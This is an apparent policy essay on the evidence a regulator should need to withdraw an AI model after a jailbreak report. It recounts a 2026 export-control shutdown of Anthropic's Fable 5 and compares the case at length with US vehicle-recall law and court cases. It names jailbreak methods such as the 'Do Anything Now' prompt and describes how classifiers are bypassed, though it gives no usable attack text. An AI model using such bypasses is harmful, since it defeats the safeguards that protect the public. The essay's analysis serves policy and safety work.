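# How Much Evidence a Jailbreak Report Should Need Before a Regulator Withdraws an AI Model

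## What happened when one jailbreak report took an AI model offline?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to block. People have been finding jailbreaks since the first chatbots appeared, and developers usually patch them while the model stays in service. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, a new model from the AI company Anthropic. About a day after the report reached the White House, the US Commerce Department put Fable 5 and its sister model, Claude Mythos 5, under export controls, and Anthropic switched both off for all users worldwide. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days.

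Governments force dangerous products off the market in many industries, usually under rules about evidence. US law on vehicle recalls, for instance, covers what counts as a defect and who has to prove it. No comparable rules existed for jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote afterwards, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act". Officials and the company therefore had to argue the June case in a single afternoon without one.

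### Safeguards, and why they sometimes fail

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, learns from text, and some of what it learns could help a person do harm. Developers therefore train the model to refuse certain requests. On its own, this training used to be easy to defeat. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes "Do Anything Now", a passage of text that users of the first ChatGPT could add to almost any forbidden question. The model would then answer questions about hacking, chemical weapons or prohibited sexual content.

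Developers have since added safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs and block those they classify as dangerous. A classifier runs separately from the main model, so it keeps running even if a user persuades the model not to refuse. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system passes the request to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Developers also use monitoring, searching past use of the model for signs of misuse. Anthropic calls the combination "defense in depth" because each layer misses some attacks, and the company hopes that few will get past all of them.

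A classifier has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that look like them. An intruder searches a program for flaws in order to break in, and the program's own engineers search for the same flaws in order to repair them. Such work is dual use, meaning useful to both attackers and defenders. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block a wide band of requests that it thought were probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". As a result, ordinary users have some of their requests blocked. The margin also makes jailbreaks harder to judge, because a person can get an answer the system should have blocked and still learn nothing dangerous. Much of the argument in June was about whether Amazon's researchers had done only that.

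Jailbreaks also differ in how many prohibited behaviours they unblock. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one or a few specific behaviours, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range with one technique, as "Do Anything Now" did.

Anthropic says that probably no AI model can ever be fully robust to jailbreaks. The company has an interest in that being true, but CNAS reaches much the same conclusion and explains why. A model or classifier learns where to refuse from examples, so it can only approximate the boundary between what to allow and what to block. Better examples make the approximation more accurate, but some requests will always fall on the wrong side, and a patient attacker can look for them. Recent tests are consistent with this. In January 2026 Anthropic reported defences in which testers had found no universal jailbreak after more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming (testing a system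 by attacking it, with its developer's or a government's consent), though they did find narrower ones. In April the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

CNAS adds that good defences can make attacks rare and expensive in practice, so "all models are vulnerable" is no excuse for weak safeguards. But a regulator can learn very little about any one model from the existence of a jailbreak. A rule that withdrew every model with a known jailbreak would remove almost all models from the market.

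### From release to shutdown, 9 to 12 June

Since April, Anthropic had offered an earlier Mythos model only to selected organisations, because it judged the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws too dangerous for general release. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in Fortune's *The week that changed AI* that the first recipients were 12 American technology and financial firms, which were to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers did. The list grew, and trust between Anthropic and the government suffered. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of Chinese ties. A source close to Anthropic said that the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm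 when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the public with cybersecurity safeguards in place, while a small number of vetted partners received Mythos 5, which had those safeguards lifted. Anthropic's staff, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had already spent thousands of hours red-teaming Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release, describes breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

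A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed almost at once to have jailbroken Fable 5, and posted screenshots of the model discussing explosives, chemistry and cybersecurity. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that he had coaxed the model past its conversational refusals but had not defeated the separate classifiers. The company also said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general information already in public sources. Whether or not Pliny's claim was right, the dispute shows how loosely people use the word "jailbreak". Pliny applied it to getting the model to discuss these subjects, while Anthropic wanted to reserve it for cases in which the core safeguards fail and the user gets meaningful help with something dangerous.

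Amazon carried more weight as a source because it is one of Anthropic's largest investors and a cloud provider whose advice governments seek on security. Its researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic first, according to Herrera and Nolan. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with the White House and then with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say it came up in passing on a call about something else, but a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico, for *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), that the administration had asked the company for feedback. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning,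 according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

On the morning of Friday 12 June, Bessent met the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and others to decide what to do. A White House official told Politico that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". That afternoon Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with them. He argued that the bypass was specific and carried less risk than a broad jailbreak. He asked for more time and information, and did not commit to taking the model down.

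The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It was an export-control measure that immediately required Anthropic to have a government licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everybody.

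The government never formally ordered a worldwide shutdown, but it seems to have wanted one. A US official later told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick that night when he realised the models would have to come down, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

### The way back

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. Meanwhile, nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had written to Lutnick and Cairncross asking them to lift the restrictions. According to Bracy in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, they argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good, and that the order had taken a valuable tool away from defenders.

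The technical work continued through the second half of the month. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, judged the company's changes inadequate and asked for more.

Lutnick relented in stages. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations but kept Fable 5 under restriction, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, but its access was limited to those organisations, while Fable 5 relied on its safeguards alone. Restoring Mythos 5 first therefore makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could reach the model's abilities.

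On 30 June, after 18 days, Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. He cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion is the export-control term for goods ending up with people who should not have them. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique.

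### What each side says happened

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers and used to be the White House's AI czar, gave the administration's fullest public account in a post on X on 13 June. According to Sacks, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way through the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls when Amodei refused. Sacks thought this was poor conduct from a company that had made its name on safety. A senior White House official told Politico that officials had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to work with them.

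Anthropic responded on the night of the shutdown with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a potential narrow jailbreak, and that Lutnick's letter contained no specific details of the national security concern. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It objected to "recalling" a product with hundreds of millions of users on these grounds. People close to the company denied that there had been any begging. One of them told Politico that the White House had simply set a 90-minute deadline without giving details of the threat.

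The two accounts agree on more than their tone suggests. Both sides accept that Amazon's researchers found a technique, and by 30 June Anthropic itself was describing it as a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. No one disputes that the government wanted the model down on 12 June and that Anthropic left it up until the letter came. Anthropic's complaint about "verbal evidence" covered only what the government had handed over. In the same statement, Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed a written report that it believed was the basis of the order, so it had something to respond to, although it could not be certain that the order rested on that report.

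Whether Amodei "refused" depends partly on what counts as a refusal. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking described Anthropic's opening position as "no, we're not going to do anything", while a source close to the company said it never refused to resolve the issue. Both descriptions could fit if Amodei disputed the seriousness of the problem, asked for more information and promised nothing. The accounts of the timing are also compatible. Anthropic's side puts the ultimatum at about 1 p.m., so the 90 minutes ran out nearly three hours before the letter arrived, which left time that afternoon for both a deadline and hours of pleading.

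A fix was probably not a real option on 12 June. Anthropic took more than two weeks, and had at least one attempt rejected, before it produced changes that the government would accept. The practical choice that day was whether to take Fable 5 down voluntarily or under orders.

The parties' public statements also don't settle what the government knew before it acted or what CAISI thought of the safeguards. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, told a congressional hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. Since Jassy's warning came on Thursday and the letter on Friday afternoon, any official test of the jailbreak itself must have been quick. Kessler may have meant earlier testing of the model rather than a test of the jailbreak. Anthropic reports that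 CAISI's researchers found both the original and the revised safeguards "extraordinarily strong", which is hard to reconcile with the US official's account of CAISI sending the company back to do more.

It is also unclear how much of the decision rested on the jailbreak. Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which military uses he meant. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor's Albergotti (2026), for *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos.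 Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion influenced the decision, the evidence in Amazon's report did not need to be as strong as the public argument implied, and Anthropic was rebutting only part of the case against it.

The two sides also focused on different facts. Officials looked at what Mythos could do if its guardrails failed, while Anthropic looked at what this one technique had actually obtained. One official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. The officials' reasoning would ultimately justify withdrawing any sufficiently capable model over almost any jailbreak, and every such model will have one. Under Anthropic's reasoning, a model would stay in service until somebody demonstrated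 a jailbreak that released something new and dangerous, and an attacker might find one before researchers did. A regulator who finds both results unacceptable needs to decide which facts about a jailbreak should determine whether a model is withdrawn.

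## What is a safety defect in a vehicle, and who has to prove it?

Vehicle regulators have faced a similar choice for sixty years. Every car can fail, so the possibility of failure alone cannot justify a recall, but waiting for deaths would mean acting too late to prevent them. Congress tried to set a standard between these extremes in the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, applies the Act today.

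NHTSA can demand a recall over a defect only if the vehicle has one and it relates to "motor vehicle safety". Section 30102 of title 49 of the U.S. Code defines that phrase as performance that protects the public against "unreasonable risk of accidents" arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and against unreasonable risk of death or injury in an accident. The definition of a defect, as quoted in NHTSA's guide for owners, *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, is circular because it covers "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material". More usefully, the guide lists steering parts that break suddenly and wheels that crack as safety defects, and excludes faulty air conditioning, poor paint and ordinary wear.

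Section 30118 requires a manufacturer that learns of a safety defect in its vehicles to tell NHTSA and the owners. The manufacturer must then fix the defect free of charge. If it does not act, the same section lets NHTSA order it to. A vehicle that breaks a specific federal safety standard must also be recalled, but NHTSA can measure that vehicle against a written rule. The defect provisions deal with hazards that have no written rule, and jailbreaks currently have none.

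### From complaint to court

Vehicle owners do not have to prove a defect to file a complaint with NHTSA, and a complaint alone does not establish one. Owners can file by telephone or online, and the agency's staff review every report, but no set number of complaints triggers an investigation. Damavandi and Astvansh explain in *Unveiling Regulatory Operations* that manufacturers must also submit quarterly figures on deaths, injuries and property damage.

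Staff in NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation then screen the complaints for a trend. They compare the number of complaints and the harm reported with the number of vehicles built and their years on the road. They also grade each complaint from 1 to 5 for severity, and a 5 is reason enough to open an investigation. Anyone can petition for an investigation, and NHTSA must publish its reasons if it refuses.

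The first formal stage is usually a preliminary evaluation. NHTSA asks the manufacturer for its records of complaints, crashes, warranty claims and part sales, and the manufacturer can give its view of the problem. It must provide this information, but at this stage it does not have to prove that the vehicle is safe. Damavandi and Astvansh count 628 investigations of all types that NHTSA opened between January 2009 and May 2021, about 50 a year.

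If the office still suspects a defect, it moves on to an engineering analysis, which can include inspections, tests and surveys of owners. At this stage, the investigators must persuade a panel of experts from across the agency that the evidence justifies a recall. If the panel agrees, NHTSA may give the manufacturer a last chance to present new data, and then sends it a letter requesting a recall. Investigations generally take up to 12 months, according to NHTSA.

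Most manufacturers agree to a recall by this point. If one refuses, NHTSA can publish an initial decision that the vehicle contains a safety defect, but it must share the evidence behind it. In a notice about suspect air bag inflators in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, NHTSA said it had given the manufacturers even the confidential parts of its file, under a protective agreement. NHTSA can make a final decision and order a recall only after the manufacturer and the public have had a chance to comment. Vehicle law therefore requires the regulator to share, before it orders a recall, the kind of detailed evidence that Anthropic said the government had not given it in June.

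The manufacturer can challenge even a final order in a federal district court, or refuse to comply and wait for the government to sue. The trial is *de novo*, so the judge hears the evidence afresh instead of reviewing the agency's decision. The government must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, which means it must show that its claims are more likely true than not. It also cannot rely on informal guidance, because the U.S. Code requires it to allege a breach of a statute, safety standard or regulation.

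### Broken wheels and overloaded trucks

Three cases against General Motors (GM) largely established what the government has to prove. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided all three. The first, *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), which lawyers call *Wheels*, involved about 200,000 pickup trucks from the 1960 to 1965 model years with an optional three-piece wheel that could suddenly collapse. The government had sworn statements from 160 owners reporting 436 failures. A statistician estimated that the government could have documented 1,503 failures if it had contacted every owner known to have reported one. GM blamed the owners, many of whom had loaded their trucks with heavy campers.

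The D.C. Circuit held that a part is defective if it has "a significant number of failures in normal operation", and that normal operation includes the careless things that owners can be expected to do. It rejected the trial judge's ruling that a large number of failures proved a defect, whatever had caused them. It also rejected GM's position that only failures in trucks kept within the manual's limits should count.

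"Significant" is a low bar. The judges explained in a footnote that it means more than a trivial number and need not be a substantial percentage of the parts produced. A court should consider the failure rate, the rates for comparable parts, and how much the vehicle's safety depends on the part. GM had fitted 810,000 of these wheels, so even 1,503 failures would have been fewer than one in 500. GM did not deny that the number was significant.

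The court then had to decide who should explain the failures. The government must rule out age and ordinary wear, which was easy for a wheel that GM had designed to last as long as the truck. After that, the court presumes that the failures happened in normal use. To rebut that presumption, the manufacturer has to prove that owners abused the product in ways it could not reasonably have foreseen. Otherwise, the government would have had to show that nobody had grossly overloaded any of the trucks whose wheels broke.

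A manufacturer's statements to its customers partly determine which uses it should foresee. GM put a plate on each truck giving a maximum weight of 7,500 pounds, although the real limit with these wheels was between 5,500 and 6,700. Its 1965 brochure showed one of the pickups carrying a camper and towing a boat. Still, some of the government's own witnesses had gone well over the limit, one to 9,700 pounds, so the judges sent the case back for a trial on whether such overloading was foreseeable.

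A jailbreak is also a kind of misuse, but GM's argument that the user is to blame would probably fail for an AI developer under *Wheels*, because AI companies test their safeguards against attack and can hardly call the attacks unforeseeable. But the judges also read the Act as a "commonsense" balance between safety and cost, under which manufacturers do not have to make parts that never fail. On that reading, a single successful attack on a safeguard would be weak evidence of a defect.

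*Wheels* also established that the government can prove a defect without knowing why the part fails. NHTSA's engineers thought the wheels had a manufacturing flaw, and GM called their metallurgy "absolutely unfounded". The court did not have to decide who was right, because a part's record of failures on the road can be enough on its own. This would be a useful rule for AI models, since researchers can often show that a prompt works without knowing why. But it requires a performance record. The government had hundreds of wheels that had broken in use by ordinary owners, whereas Amazon had a demonstration by its own researchers.

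### When a risk is unreasonable

Two years later, the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), known as *Pitman Arms*, dealt with the second half of the test. A pitman arm is part of the steering system, and if it breaks, the driver cannot steer. GM had sold 26,424 replacement arms for its 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs, about six times as many as for the two model years before or the two after. By the appeal, GM no longer disputed that the arms were defective.

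GM argued instead that the defect was not dangerous. Its experts testified that the arms broke only under the high stress of parking and very slow turns. The cars had covered about 24 billion miles without a documented injury or death from a broken arm. One expert predicted that the cars still on the road would cause about two more injuries and put the chance of a death below 1%. The trial judge found this convincing.

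The appeals court reversed him in a single paragraph. GM had sold an unusual number of replacement arms, some arms had broken while people were driving, and a driver loses control when one breaks. The majority held that these facts were enough to show an unreasonable risk of accidents, even though the government could not identify anyone who had been hurt. The Center for Auto Safety's *United States v. General Motors (Defective Quadrajet Carburetors)* excerpts another GM case, in which the trial judge also noted that the Act does not require proof of actual harm.

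Judge Leventhal, who had written the *Wheels* opinion, dissented in part. He agreed that GM's victory could not stand, but he would have let a manufacturer try to prove that its part failed only in harmless circumstances. The majority said it agreed with much of his opinion, which discusses the evidence at far greater length than the majority opinion does. His views on that evidence are useful for thinking about a single jailbreak report, though they are not binding law.

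Leventhal gave little weight to the lack of recorded injuries. GM's forecast relied on 64 confirmed failures from its complaint files, two of which had led to accidents. Sales of replacement arms implied thousands of failures, but GM had not tried to show that its 64 were typical. Nobody knew what had happened in the others, and Leventhal held this against GM because it could have asked its dealers and customers. He added that if the cars had been new, proof of the defect would have justified an order without waiting "to see how many people would be hurt or killed". Fable 5 had been public for three days when the government acted, so the absence of known harm from it was not very informative either.

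Leventhal also considered what one incident can prove. Karen Arbuckle had testified that the steering of her 1960 Cadillac failed during a turn at 10 to 15 miles an hour, sending the car across an empty oncoming lane. GM dismissed this as only one incident. Leventhal replied that GM's experts had described such a failure as practically impossible, and that when people disagree about whether something can happen at all, one real case has "special significance". A single jailbreak would likewise have refuted a claim that nobody could break Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic had never made that claim. The government also had evidence from thousands of replaced arms, so it was not asking the court to infer a widespread defect from Arbuckle's car alone.

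Leventhal distinguished a widespread defect from the occasional "lemon", a car that leaves the factory with a bad part. He thought Congress had left lemons to the manufacturer's quality control, even when the bad part was vital. To justify a recall, the government has to show that the problem affects a class of vehicles, using either an unusually high failure rate or tests showing that failure is likely in normal conditions. Jailbreak researchers could more easily provide the second kind of evidence, because they can run tests before anyone has misused the model.

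### Why 4,000 complaints were not enough

In the third case, the government had far more complaints but lost. GM had built about a million of its 1980 "X-cars", and drivers reported that the rear wheels locked too early under braking and sent the car into a spin. When the trial began, NHTSA had more than 3,500 such complaints, over 300 of them involving injuries or deaths. The total later passed 4,000. Twelve experienced drivers testified that they had each lost control more than once under moderate braking. GM's test drivers had reported rear-wheel lock-up before the car went on sale.

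In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for GM after 113 days of trial. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988) because the government had failed to show a defect across the whole class of cars.

A skid alone did not prove a defect, because any car will skid if the driver brakes too hard for the road, even when every component is working properly. Rear wheels locking first was not a fault either, since many American cars were designed that way to stop in a shorter distance, and NHTSA's own braking standard encouraged it. The government accepted most of this, so it had to show that the X-car's wheels locked *prematurely*, meaning sooner than a driver would reasonably expect.

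A complaint about a skid could not easily show that, because the cause might have been the brakes, the driver, the tyres or a wet road. In a passage reproduced in the Center for Auto Safety's *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)*, the judges called this circumstantial evidence and contrasted it with the wheels and pitman arms of the earlier cases, which they described as "tell-tale, eloquent manifestations of a defect".

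Publicity may also have inflated the number of complaints. NHTSA had fewer than 300 complaints about the car in mid-1981. In January 1983 it gave television networks a film of an X-car spinning out of control, which an estimated 53 million people saw. By that August it had more than 2,000 complaints. Some drivers may have reported skids they would otherwise have blamed on the weather.

Jailbreaks raise the X-car problem more often than the broken-wheel problem. Everyone can see that a broken wheel has failed, but when a model helps a user find a software flaw, somebody first has to decide whether it should have refused. Fable 5's safety margin covered many requests that were probably harmless. A regulator could collect thousands of examples of a model answering questions it was meant to block and still not have shown a safety failure, because it would first need to define which answers count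 as one.

### What a recall does

In a vehicle recall, the manufacturer writes to the registered owners, describes the defect and its risks, and offers a free repair, replacement or refund. Owners can often keep driving in the meantime. NHTSA's public handout *Vehicle Safety Recalls* explains that this depends on how severe the defect is, and that owners should stop driving at once if they receive a "Do not drive" notice.

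Such warnings are rare. Figures in NHTSA's annual recall report (2026) imply that at most about 6% of the vehicles recalled between 2021 and 2025 came with advice not to drive them or to park them outside, away from buildings. Other owners could keep driving while they waited for a repair. About a fifth of vehicle recalls in those years had no final remedy within two months, and 41, covering about 6 million vehicles, had none for over a year. Many owners never get the repair. On average, manufacturers had fixed about 73% of the vehicles in each 2024 recall.

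Manufacturers can fix some recalled vehicles with over-the-air software updates, without a trip to the garage. Between 2021 and 2025, they used such updates to fix all or part of the problem in recalls covering about 21 million vehicles, counting a vehicle once for each recall. Software that does the driving can also be recalled. In 2025, Waymo and Zoox, which run driverless taxis, both recalled automated driving systems.

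Anthropic complained in June about the government "recalling" its product, but a recall in this sense would have been much less disruptive. The company would have told users about the jailbreak and kept Fable 5 in service while it prepared and installed a new classifier. Cutting off every user overnight was more like disabling every car of one model. The tests in *Wheels* and *Pitman Arms* therefore set the evidence needed for a fairly mild measure. A regulator who applied them to AI would need a separate reason to think the same evidence justified withdrawing a model.

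### Who starts recalls

The government seldom has to prove a defect in court, because manufacturers start most recalls themselves. NHTSA counts 997 recalls in 2025, including those of tyres, child seats and other equipment, and 874 of them (88%) began without its involvement. *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, attributes this to the manufacturer's legal duty to report any safety defect it finds and recall the vehicles, whether or not NHTSA has noticed the defect. The other 123 recalls followed an NHTSA investigation, but the agency ordered none of them.

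The 88% makes the system look more voluntary than it is. The 123 recalls that NHTSA influenced covered 15.8 million of the 31.3 million vehicles and pieces of equipment recalled that year, or just over half. From 2005 to 2025, the share was 44%. Manufacturers seem to handle many smaller problems on their own, while the agency plays a larger part in the biggest recalls, which are presumably also the most expensive.

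The duty to report also means that the regulator hears about defects from the manufacturer itself. An AI developer under a similar duty would have to tell the regulator about serious jailbreaks it found and share what it knew about them. In June, by contrast, officials were judging Amazon's account of Anthropic's product.

### Can NHTSA act at once?

NHTSA does not appear to have the power to order a dangerous vehicle off the road immediately. It must hear from the manufacturer before making a final decision, and a manufacturer can delay the remedy for years by going to court. The investigation in *Wheels* began in 1968, and the case was still waiting for a trial in 1975.

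In 1974, Congress gave NHTSA the power to require a manufacturer to send owners a provisional notice of the defect while a case is in court, but the manufacturer does not have to pay for repairs until the case is over. According to a Senate report cited by the D.C. Circuit, about 75% of owners responded to recalls when the manufacturer paid for repairs, but only 7.6% did in one case where GM refused to pay.

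NHTSA can move faster when the manufacturer cooperates. In July 1981 it gave GM five working days to commit to fixing the X-car's brakes, and GM agreed to a partial recall in two. Without cooperation, a recall takes weeks even in an emergency. In April 2026 NHTSA issued its first recall order in decades, over replacement air bag inflators that it blamed for several deaths. Sidley describes the agency as clearly in a hurry, but it still allowed 15 days for public comment and took 27 days between its initial and final decisions.

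When a manufacturer objects, the recall procedure is slower than the order against Anthropic, which took about a day. Delay is easier to accept with cars because a defect usually hurts people one crash at a time, and NHTSA can roughly estimate how much harm another month will cause. Officials who feared that a foreign military might get Mythos's abilities had no such estimate, and repairing the model later would not have undone the harm.

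## How few failures have been enough for a recall?

The government took General Motors to court with hundreds of broken wheels in one case and thousands of replaced steering parts in another, which seems like far more evidence than a single jailbreak report. NHTSA has also pursued recalls over far fewer failures when each one was likely to kill somebody. Two recent cases involve air bag inflators, the metal canisters that fill an air bag with gas during a crash. When an inflator ruptures, it explodes and throws metal fragments at the person the air bag is meant to protect. NHTSA ordered a recall in one case after twelve ruptures. In the other, it proposed recalling about 51 million inflators after seven ruptures on US roads, and then backed away.

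### Twelve ruptures and an unknown number of inflators

The recall order of April 2026 covers replacement air bag inflators marked "DTN60DB". Twelve had ruptured, killing ten drivers and severely injuring two. NHTSA's *Final Decision That Certain Frontal Driver Air Bag Inflators* lists each rupture, from Dallas in May 2023 to Clarksdale, Mississippi, in February 2026. At least ten were in cars whose previous air bag had gone off in an earlier crash. The marking points to Jilin Province Detiannuo Safety Technology, a Chinese company known as DTN. Unknown importers brought the inflators into the United States, probably illegally.

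NHTSA could not calculate a failure rate because it did not know how many of these inflators were in the country. It did note that every one known to have been in a crash had ruptured. That 100% rate partly reflects how the agency found out about them. Investigators looked at the markings because a driver had died or been badly hurt. If one of these inflators had worked properly, nobody would have had a reason to report it.

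NHTSA decided that it didn't need a failure rate. Its *Initial Decision That Certain Frontal Driver Air Bag Inflators* (2026) found the number of failures "sufficient to establish a safety defect" because of the harm each failure caused. A faulty inflator of this kind can itself kill someone in a crash they would otherwise have survived.

DTN objected that nobody could prove the inflators had caused the deaths, because poor installation or another faulty part might have been to blame. NHTSA answered with autopsies and police reports. In one case the examiner attributed the death to a neck wound from a cylindrical object marked "DTN60DB". DTN offered no alternative cause for any of the twelve crashes.

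DTN also argued that the inflators were probably counterfeits, and that it had never sold any directly to the US market except to a law firm. NHTSA replied that the company had given no evidence of this and that it didn't matter, because the agency had to find a safety defect in the equipment, and inflators with this marking had one, whoever made them.

The order came 190 days after NHTSA opened an engineering analysis on 21 October 2025. To save time, the agency skipped the preliminary evaluation, the customary letter requesting a recall and the public hearing. But it had received its first complaint about a fatal rupture in June 2023, and it knew of eight crashes by the time it opened the analysis. For part of that period it could not tell who had made the ruptured parts. Four more drivers died between the opening of the analysis and the order. Their deaths made the case more urgent, but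 they seem to have added little to the proof that the inflators were dangerous.

The order immediately banned the sale and import of the inflators. It could do less about those already in cars, because nobody has a list of the cars that contain them. An eleventh driver died in Dallas on 27 August 2026, according to Daily Voice's *11 Killed By Banned Air Bag Inflators, Feds Say* (2026). The car was a Chevrolet Equinox, while all the earlier deaths had been in Chevrolet Malibus and Hyundai Sonatas. NHTSA had written in April that it had no reason to think the problem was confined to those two models.

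NHTSA may find it harder to act on a dozen failures than the DTN order implies. Sidley suggests that the agency could act quickly and explain itself briefly partly because DTN was unlikely to mount much of a legal challenge in the United States. NHTSA explained its DTN decision in about 3,000 words. Its 2024 notice about inflators from ARC Automotive, a Tennessee company backed by most of the car industry, ran to more than 21,000.

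### Seven ruptures and a common weld

ARC designed the inflators in the 2024 case and made them from 2000 to 2018. Another supplier, Delphi, made about 11 million of them under licence. Thirteen vehicle manufacturers installed the inflators in about 49 million US vehicles. Seven inflators ruptured on US roads between January 2009 and March 2023, injuring at least seven people and killing a woman in Michigan. Four more ruptured abroad, killing at least one person.

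NHTSA opened its investigation in July 2015, after two of the ruptures, and asked ARC for a recall in April 2023. ARC refused and, according to the Federal Register notice, called the seven ruptures "random 'one-off' manufacturing anomalies". Fortune (2023) reported that ARC also admitted it could not say for sure whether its inflators would rupture again. But ARC argued that the law protects people from unreasonable risks and does not require equipment that never fails. Courts have said much the same, so NHTSA had to explain why the risk from such a rare failure was unreasonable.

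NHTSA based much of its answer on a common cause. ARC joined the parts of each inflator by friction welding, which means spinning one piece of metal against another until the heat melts them, then pressing them together. This leaves surplus metal called weld flash. Gas can leave the inflator only through one small hole, and if a loose piece of weld flash blocks it, pressure can rise until the canister bursts. A poor weld can also fail by itself. NHTSA found signs of excess pressure or a weak weld in all seven US ruptures. Every plant had used the same welding process, so the agency concluded that any of the 51 million inflators might rupture.

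NHTSA also had evidence from the factories. ARC had reported 34 ruptures during routine tests of new inflators, and at least 23 of them resembled the ruptures on the road. In 2017 ARC began using automated cameras to look for debris inside each inflator after welding. Earlier inflators had gone into cars without this inspection. By March 2023 ARC had rejected 195,166 inflators because of what the cameras found, and NHTSA knew of no rupture on the road in an inflator that had passed.

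ARC had also reproduced the failure in a 2016 test, in which four of 50 inflators ruptured. It identified five manufacturing variables that seemed to make a rupture more likely when they were outside their limits. The 8% rupture rate in the test is no guide to the rate on the road, where ruptures are thousands of times rarer. The test was useful because it showed that the failure could happen again and gave some idea of the cause. Further attempts in 2017 to reproduce the failure more precisely were unsuccessful. NHTSA took this to mean that several variables had to combine, although it could equally mean that nobody fully understood the fault.

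Amazon's demonstration in June provided similar evidence. It showed that a particular failure could occur under conditions the researchers had chosen, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use or how much harm it would do.

### Failures per inflator or per deployment

ARC and several car manufacturers wanted to divide the seven ruptures by all 51 million inflators, which gives a failure rate of about one in 7.3 million. NHTSA divided by the number of inflators that had deployed, which it estimated at 1,349,802 between 2000 and 2023. That gives one in 192,829, a rate about 38 times higher.

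NHTSA's method is better for judging whether the part is defective. An inflator can rupture only when it deploys, so fifteen years sitting unused in a steering wheel is not evidence that it works. Including millions of untested inflators in the calculation makes the part look safer without any evidence that it is.

A regulator still needs a count of all the inflators to decide how urgently to act, because the total affects how many will deploy in future. At NHTSA's rate, another million deployments would mean about five more ruptures.

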